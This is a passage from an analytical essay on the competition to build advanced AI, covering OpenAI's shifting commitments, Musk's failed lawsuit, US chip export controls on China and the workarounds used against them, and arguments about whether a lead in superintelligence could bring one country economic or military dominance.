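The company has also changed its other commitments. It altered its mission statement six times in nine years (Gioino 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*), and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. In April 2026 Altman, in *Our principles*, promised to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", and predicted periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. He did not mention OpenAI's earlier promise to stop competing. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates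 guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls the new approach to competition a 180-degree shift, which slightly overstates the change, since OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026 and Altman's text does not withdraw it.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, a year after starting his own AI company, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a nonprofit and then turning it into a business to enrich themselves. He argued that he had understood the full extent of this change only in 2023. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of a 2025 restructuring that turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

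OpenAI (2024), by contrast, says that Musk questioned the nonprofit from the start, agreed in 2017 that a for-profit company was the next step, demanded a majority of the shares and absolute control, and left when the others refused. Brockman, Sutskever and colleagues (2024) complained that Musk had told them they would fail, started a competitor, and sued them once they were making progress.

The emails partly support both accounts. Musk suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit in November 2015, and his 2017 terms would have given him initial control. But when those talks collapsed, he said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. In January 2018 Brockman listed remaining a nonprofit among the things OpenAI must try its best to do, and OpenAI announced its capped-profit company 14 months later. OpenAI chose which emails to publish on its website,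 so its selection favours its side, but messages that embarrassed Altman also came out in the lawsuit.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury decided in under two hours that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the harms had to have occurred after August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. The jury found that any harm had come earlier. A third claim failed because it depended on one of the others, according to Field (2026).

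The jury did not rule on the merits, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke a binding promise to its founders or the public. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

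The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce an AI company's founding ideals in court. Musk had given tens of millions of dollars, helped write the mission and could afford any lawyer, but he still failed to get a ruling on the central question. A company can also change its commitments a little at a time, and someone who waits until the change looks serious may miss the deadline to sue.

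### Whether more laboratories made anyone safer

OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all added to the competition in AI, whatever their founders intended. OpenAI is the clearest case of a laboratory that set out to prevent one firm's control and became another competitor. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI, and their struggle against a single owner began when they sold the company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and safety was at least as prominent in their reasons as the fear of one owner. Musk started xAI after failing to get control of OpenAI, so it is hard to separate his fear of a rival from his wish to run the leading laboratory himself.

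Critics have good reason to think this fear made AI more dangerous. Fear of DeepMind led OpenAI to bid up salaries and hurry to produce impressive results. Musk advised in 2016 that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", which is sensible for one company but leads to an unnecessarily fast race if they all do it. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, OpenAI later released its chatbot ChatGPT rather hastily after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Before that, companies had been fairly cautious about releasing models. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after ChatGPT caught on.

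That does not prove that the world would have been safer without OpenAI. Without a serious rival, Google might have developed AI more slowly, but it would also have faced less pressure to explain itself, and Chinese companies might have caught up anyway. Altman's original argument also has some merit, because if nobody could have stopped AI, a second laboratory at least gave researchers, customers and governments an alternative to Google. But the argument assumes that AI would have arrived at the same time either way, and a new competitor can make it arrive sooner.

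In March 2016, Brockman made the case for several competitors when a journalist's fact-checker asked about OpenAI's strategy. He wrote that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, but admitted that OpenAI didn't have all the answers. A laboratory that went wrong would then have rivals that could expose it, hire its staff or help defend against it. The case is strongest if AI improves gradually. If an intelligence explosion let a leader pull far ahead within months, the others would soon be too weak to restrain it, and competition with them might mainly have made it hurry.

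Having several competitors also does little to keep AI under human control. In 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and he wanted OpenAI to say publicly that it would not risk destroying the world in a close race. If each laboratory had an independent 5 percent chance of building AI that escaped control with catastrophic results, the risk from five laboratories would be about 23 percent. The real risks are not independent, because the laboratories use similar methods and learn from one another's mistakes. But the total could be higher still if competition made each laboratory less careful.

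## 2017–2026: the United States and China treat AI leadership as national power

While OpenAI's founders were arguing about who should control AGI, governments were starting to treat leadership in AI as a source of national power. Until 2024, officials' statements mainly concerned AI that could recognise images, guide drones or make factories more productive. Most of these statements were not early signs of a race to superhuman AI, though people now quote them that way.

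### From a board game to a Manhattan Project

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the ancient Chinese board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, later called its victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Chinese military writers also took notice, because a program that planned well on a board might help commanders plan battles.

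Two months after Ke Jie lost, China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It aimed for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The 2030 goal worried Musk at OpenAI. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition, but it planned for ordinary AI in industry, public services and defence.

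In September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world" (quoted in Horowitz, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*). He was speaking to students about AI in general, rather than superhuman AI in particular, and did not explain how the leader would come to rule the world. He also said that nobody should have a monopoly.

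The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that America was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Its report mostly covered existing AI and its near successors, in weapons, intelligence work and the economy.

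The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further in November 2024, proposing a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. It described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which would make it superhuman AI. The proposal was only advice to Congress. The Trump administration then announced that it was pursuing "global AI dominance", a phrase that could mean anything from selling the most chips to building superhuman AI first.

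### Why inventing something first may not be enough

Horowitz, a political scientist, doubted that the country that invents a technology necessarily gains the most power from it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw the planes as spotters for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare.

Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon, because it has many uses. He argued that if the AI that armies need is close to what companies sell, it will spread quickly and no country will keep its lead for long. If the most important military uses need separate defence research, they will be harder for rivals to copy, and the first country to develop them will gain more. The same could happen if computing power became so expensive that only the richest countries and companies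 could afford the best AI.

Either way, armed forces have to adopt the technology. In Horowitz's theory, adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much it disrupts the organisation. An air force run by fighter pilots may resist drones even if it can easily afford them. Leading militaries find such changes especially hard to justify because they believe they are already ahead. He feared that the United States might invent the technology and then fall behind in using it, as Britain did with aircraft carriers.

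Both of Horowitz's scenarios have partly come true. Companies produce the leading models, and Chinese firms often match American advances within months, but few organisations have enough compute to train such models. Horowitz left superintelligence out of his analysis because experts could not agree whether it was near or centuries away. His argument still partly applies to it, because although a superhuman AI might work out how an army should reorganise, generals would have to trust it enough to follow its advice.

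### How chip controls are meant to preserve a lead

In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips, and that he wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, to export chips to China that exceeded certain limits on processing performance and the speed of connections between chips. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the best chips for training AI. BIS also restricted the machines, parts and American expertise that Chinese factories would need to make similar chips.

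BIS chose to control chips because the other ingredients of AI are much harder to stop at a border. Researchers publish their ideas or take them to new jobs, and anyone who steals a model's weights can easily copy them. Chips are physical objects, and their supply chain has very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China would have to replace all of these companies to become self-sufficient.

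A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or take longer to train large ones, and can run fewer experiments to find better methods. It can also serve fewer customers, so it earns less to fund its next model. Chip controls would matter even more in an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research. The number of AI researchers would then depend on how many copies a country's computers could run, so a country with a fifth of the chips might have a fifth of the researchers.

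The export controls cannot take away knowledge that China already has, and better methods let its developers do more with the same chips. They also give Beijing a strong reason to pay for a domestic chip industry. The controls are therefore better at delaying China than at making a lead permanent, unless the leading country uses the extra time to do something decisive.

### How Chinese companies get round the controls

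Nvidia created the first workaround by designing the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips that kept them just within the 2022 export limits. After BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed the much weaker H20.

Chinese companies also rented chips they could not buy. In its October 2023 rule, BIS barred exports of chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there could serve Chinese customers without any chip entering China. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not an export, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government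 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Chips also reach China through smugglers and front companies, though nobody outside the trade knows how many. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath that some of its chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

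Official approval is not much of a safeguard either. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, New York Times reporters visited the address of New Matrix, a Chinese company with US permission to buy H200 chips, and found an empty building. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front, and its owners had ties to an investment firm under US restrictions. A university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

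### Washington allows the H200 and Beijing holds it back

Days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips but has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. This in effect returned American policy to the lead of a "couple of generations" that Sullivan had called inadequate.

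Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set in January 2026 for H200 sales to China. The sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for domestic use. Independent testers in the United States had to examine the chips, and the US charged a 25 percent tariff when the chips arrived on their way to China.

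BIS does not seem to have applied these conditions very strictly. Three people told The Information that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The Commerce Department had also shown Nvidia the conditions in advance, and Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments. Nvidia's lawyer then explained the Chinese companies' position to American officials, according to a congressional committee's summary reported by The Straits Times. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of their changes.

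But few of the chips reached China at first, largely because Beijing did not want its companies to depend on them. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. Companies had to keep most of their US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips per company, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November a large stockpile had built up in Hong Kong (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

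Reports of how many chips China is getting often mix up approvals, stocks and deliveries.

| What the figure counts | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington approved for Chinese companies, December 2025 to May 2026 | nearly 900,000 | The Straits Times |
| H200s that Washington approved for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | more than 400,000 | Cybernews |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | CNA |
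| H200s that several large internet companies had each obtained by November 2026 | about 10,000 each | CNA |

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. That would be $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. If Kessler was right that very few had arrived by July, Nvidia may not have counted most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the number of chips, which comes from two unnamed people, may be wrong.

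In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but it gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese companies still want American hardware. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that the export rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list prices.

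### The new limit on renting chips

On 19 November 2026 BIS introduced a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. It requires a licence to supply the chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles), or about 750 H100 or H200 chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that data centres working as one network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips between buildings.

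The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for buyers headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. At the same time, BIS formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights.

BIS now maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. The National Law Review mocks this claim, and it will surprise many data-centre operators. There was also disagreement inside the administration. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. It also called the products "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips", although companies use the same processors for ordinary AI, so an official who uses the word superintelligence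 in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean superhuman AI.

Congress wants to make it harder for a president to trade away the chip export controls. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where the chips are. The Match Act would press allies to stop servicing China's chip-making machines. The bills gained support after Huang admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials are investigating over possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. None of the bills was law yet, and analysts expected the new curbs to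 strain the truce between Trump and Xi, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

### Whether the controls have worked

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Investors sold Nvidia shares, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion in a day. Many commentators concluded that export controls had failed, because a Chinese laboratory had nearly caught up without the best chips.

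That conclusion goes too far. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to get round the first version of the controls and could legally sell to China until the rules were tightened in October 2023. V3's success therefore showed that the 2022 limits were too loose, but left open whether the tighter ones would work. The widely quoted cost of less than $6 million covered only the final training run, not salaries, earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

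DeepSeek still exposed a weakness in the policy, because controls on hardware could not prevent it from discovering more efficient training methods. It trained a very good model with much less compute than American companies seemed to need, and then published its methods. American companies could apply the same methods to more chips, so they did not lose their advantage. The new rule on renting is strict by comparison, since a cluster the size of the one that trained V3 would be about 2.7 times over the threshold.

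The United States has far more compute than China. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters put the American share of their total performance at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent, though it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total and Chinese owners may hide more of theirs. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investor site, cites more recent estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute expects China to have the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, about 23 percent of it abroad. Without the new rule, China would add about 1.3 million in 2027, about half of it by renting abroad. If the rule halves the rented part, China will add roughly a million instead.

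China's best models are closer to the American frontier than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that they had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Cipher Brief's estimate in April was two to three months, though tests differ in what they measure. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model with a seven-month lead can complete tasks almost four times as long, and one with a lead of two and a half months can complete tasks about 1.6 times as long.

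Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, so a country with a fifth as much compute as its rival might be only about a year behind if compute were all that mattered. Chinese companies seem to do better than that by using published research, efficient methods and rented chips. They may find it harder to serve as many customers and run as many AI agents as American companies, which could matter more if AI starts to do most AI research.

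Prices show that the chips are scarce. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, in mainland China by the end of October 2026, around three times its price a year earlier, according to one source in a report published by CNA. But Beijing's import limits also pushed up that price. The German article, citing ABC News, adds that several Chinese laboratories now take a year or more between releases instead of six months. If so, the gap with the United States may widen between Chinese releases.

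The main argument against the controls is that they give Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, a protected market to improve in. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that Huawei now expects its next AI chip three quarters earlier than planned. But when Washington allowed H200 exports to China, Beijing itself protected Huawei's market, so selling more American chips in 2026 would have weakened Huawei less than Huang suggested. Beijing may have learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers, in which case lifting the controls later would not undo the effect.

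US chip export controls have probably limited how much AI China can train and run more than the quality of its best models. They have not given the United States anything close to a permanent lead. It is harder to say how far ahead the United States would be without them, because Chinese companies would have had more chips and less reason to use them efficiently.

### What China is trying to win

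People who think that China is racing to superhuman AI can cite statements by Chinese companies. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain and that the aim beyond it was superintelligence. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, also called in April 2023 for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese term can also mean AI with many uses.

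Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. China does not seem to be talking or acting that way, at least in public, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying behind this story and benefit if fear of China keeps regulation light, though some of them probably believe it too.

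The China analyst Paul Triolo, on whom Rendall and colleagues draw, takes a similar view in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). He expects the contest to have many losers and no winner, and thinks treating AI as a race increases the danger of a conflict over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The sceptics are right that a chief executive's promise of superintelligence is weak evidence of government policy. The executive may be trying to attract investors and staff, and nobody treats the same promises from American executives as government policy.

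Official Chinese plans give more weight to the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council launched its "AI Plus" initiative to promote AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its targets are more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A country could reach those targets with AI that falls well short of superhuman.

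Beijing's treatment of the H200 also fits this view. It has left hundreds of thousands of the chips in Hong Kong to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected the first superhuman AI to decide the balance of power within a few years would probably want every good chip it could get, so this choice makes more sense if Beijing expects a long competition. But Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models and should prefer Chinese chips for running them, so Beijing does care about staying near the frontier.

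The openness of Chinese laboratories is weaker evidence, because a laboratory that is behind can publish its models to win users and recruits, as Sutskever advised when OpenAI was small. Secrecy is most useful to a leader, so DeepSeek might become more secretive if it took the lead. A government could also hide its intentions, and foreigners know little about what China's leaders say to one another about superintelligence.

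The public evidence therefore supports Rendall and Triolo's view for now, but it does not rule out a later race. American policy could help start one through the security dilemma, since Washington calls its chips "super intelligence" technology and tries to deny them to China. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race even if it is not racing now. But they note that a government determined to reach superhuman AI first would hardly have sold its rival the H200, so Washington has not been racing consistently either.

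China may gain power from AI even if it is not racing to build superhuman AI. Horowitz argues that the country that adopts a technology best can overtake the one that invented it. If superhuman AI is decades away, China could gain more from spreading ordinary AI through its factories and armed forces than the United States gains from a few months' lead in research. If superhuman AI arrives in the next few years, American companies have the better chance of building it first.

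## 2024–2026: the case that superintelligence brings one state dominance

Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, but he did not explain how. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to explain it in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a couple of years' lead in superintelligence would mean complete dominance, and that the United States and its allies therefore had to build it first.

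### From automated research to a one-sided war

Aschenbrenner expects AI to take over the work of scientists and engineers, with billions of copies working day and night, each much smarter than the best human scientist. If those copies worked on weapons, he thinks they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. They would also solve robotics, so robots could staff factories and build more robots. The factories could then produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The leading country would have better weapons than its rivals and far more of them.

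Aschenbrenner's example of what such a lead can do is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The coalition still destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If progress were fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice, because the first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's forces by hacking them. He also expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could fire them.

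The first step, automated research, has the most evidence behind it. AI agents already do part of the work at AI companies, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But a two-year lead becomes a 20-year lead only if research goes ten times as fast as it does today. Starting from a seven-month lead, the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023, research would have to go 34 times as fast. Starting from two and a half months, it would have to go almost 100 times as fast, and nobody has observed a speedup like that in any field.

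The step from faster research to better weapons is mostly extrapolation, because a weapon must also be tested, and then ordered and paid for by a government. Designing a product can take far less time than testing it. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after trials on thousands of people. Weapons usually take far longer. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001 and approved full-rate production only in 2024.

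Suppose a new weapon takes ten years, four for research and design and six for testing, building and training. If AI does the research and design ten times as fast, the weapon still takes 6.4 years, and even instant research and design would leave six. Those six years could shrink too, because good simulations could replace some tests and a frightened government would cut paperwork. But Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War requires nearly all of that time to shrink.

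Robot production could shorten the building stage, but its current growth is modest. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that output doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely between types of robot. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes 30 years. Output cannot rise much faster until new factories open, and a shortage of precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. Robots that build factories might make output grow much faster, but they do not exist yet.

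The Gulf War is evidence that a technological lead can be decisive, but the lead was not the only cause of the outcome. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that coalition troops were also much better trained, and that their technology was so deadly because the Iraqis made basic mistakes, such as failing to dig in their tanks properly. A more skilled defender would have done better against the same weapons. The coalition had also spent years buying its equipment and learning to use it, so a country that had only just designed a superior weapon would be in a much weaker position.

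Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction might slow progress, but argues that the leader would not need godlike technology, since the coalition's advantage over Iraq came from improvements such as better sensors and guided bombs. This is a fair argument, and it works best for improvements that an army can install as software on weapons it already has, because those need no new factories.

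His argument also depends on the lead lasting, and he doubted that it would on the current course. He thought China could make good enough AI chips itself and build power stations faster than the United States, since it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He also thought security at American laboratories was so weak that Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms, or even the finished model. If he was right about their security, the dominant country might be the one best at stealing the technology. He wanted the government to impose strict security on the laboratories.

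### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the Oxford research group Forethought, examines whether the leader in AI could become so rich that other countries no longer mattered. The essay presents its conclusions as tentative.

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 30 percent a year and the other by 3 percent. After ten years, the first would be about ten times as large as the second. Most growth forecasts are far below 30 percent. In a growth model from the American research organisation RAND, AI agents could raise an economy's growth rate by 3.8 percentage points in a scenario meant to represent the possible arrival of AGI. The slower economy might also speed up by copying the leader's technology.

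| Leader's growth per year | Follower's growth per year | Leader's size relative to follower after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 10.3 | 105 |
| 6.8% | 3% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 3% for two years, then 30% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The last row matters most if the follower is months or a few years behind. A two-year head start at 30 percent growth leaves the leader 1.6 times as large as its rival, which is a serious advantage but not world domination. To become ten times as large, the leader would have to keep its rival from matching its growth rate for the whole decade.

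People who expect an industrial explosion think 30 percent is too low. Today an economy can quickly add machines but not workers, so labour shortages limit growth. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output. Forethought estimates that the stock of machines and factories would double about once a year after AGI. *AI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gets a similar figure for a fully automated economy from data on American industry. Forethought took its method from Binder, so the two estimates are not independent. If two economies started at the same size and one doubled every year while the other grew at 3 percent, the first would be about 760 times as large as the second after ten years. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

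Growth might also accelerate as an economy got bigger, which would widen an early lead. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. If two economies start at sizes 2 and 1 and k is 0.025 a year, the larger is three times the size of the smaller after 10 years, five times after 15 and 21 times after 19. After 20 years, the larger economy reaches a singularity of the kind Ord describes.

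The first difficulty is that countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, and the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If the other three-quarters traded with one another, they could outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might reach about 70 percent if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. A 25 percent share cannot rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of the American economy to everyone else's would give roughly that figure. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

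No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about printing chips before it could make more chips. Forethought argues that the loss would be brief if the economy were doubling every year or faster, and that the leading country could threaten to cut off trade to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

Forethought takes the diffusion of technology more seriously. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. American AI would be most useful when combined with factories and workers, most of which are in other countries. An AI company might therefore sell its services to a German manufacturer, whose staff would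 follow the AI's instructions and build the first advanced robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to bar American companies from making some of the most profitable sales in history.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* concludes that the leading country probably could, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. The most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend the chip controls to AI itself and exclude authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try it. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version thinks this overestimates diffusion. Once AI does the research, no human will know the secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small country with years of head start could then outgrow everyone, if the others didn't attack it or cut off its trade.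 Having no human who knows the secrets would make theft harder, but rivals could still learn from the products a company sells.

Followers would probably still catch up in technology once the leader reached the limits of what is possible. Forethought points out that the leader could stay ahead anyway by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest while it was far ahead would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. But if other countries saw what was happening, they might insist on a share while they were still strong enough to get one.

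### A model of when a lead grows

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), also from RAND, models two rival blocs and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, developers learn from that use how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and slow investment counteract this feedback. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with the leader's head start set at three months to two years.

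In about half the runs, the leader ended up at least 100 times as rich as the follower. That takes a difference in growth of about 26 percentage points a year, close to the gap between 30 and 3 percent in the earlier example. A leader that rich could spend a tenth of its income on hardware each year, which would equal ten years of the follower's output. In about a fifth of the runs, the gap was closing. In the rest it was growing, but the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years.

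These figures are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the model's assumptions. One number in the model determines whether a lead in AI quality shrinks by itself, because rivals copy it, or grows by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew that number evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, so an intelligence explosion occurred in about five-eighths of the runs. Nearly four-fifths of those runs ended with a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 20 of the others. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion unlikely would therefore get a much lower figure from the same model.

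In the model, extreme dominance can also arise without an intelligence explosion, mainly because a richer bloc can keep buying more hardware. That route is slower and easier to stop. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower restricted the leader's access to technology and hardware once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one.

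Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace any human worker, works reliably and stays under human control. The model leaves out the alliances that weaker countries might form. These assumptions make dominance easier to achieve. Sytsma presents the results as a guide to how competition might work, not as a forecast.

### A coalition that shares the benefits

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a group of democracies take the lead in powerful AI by securing their supply of chips, building quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making machines from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain clear military superiority, then offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for support, until even their worst adversaries were better off giving up the contest. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme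 of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, and hoped for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies kept the upper hand.

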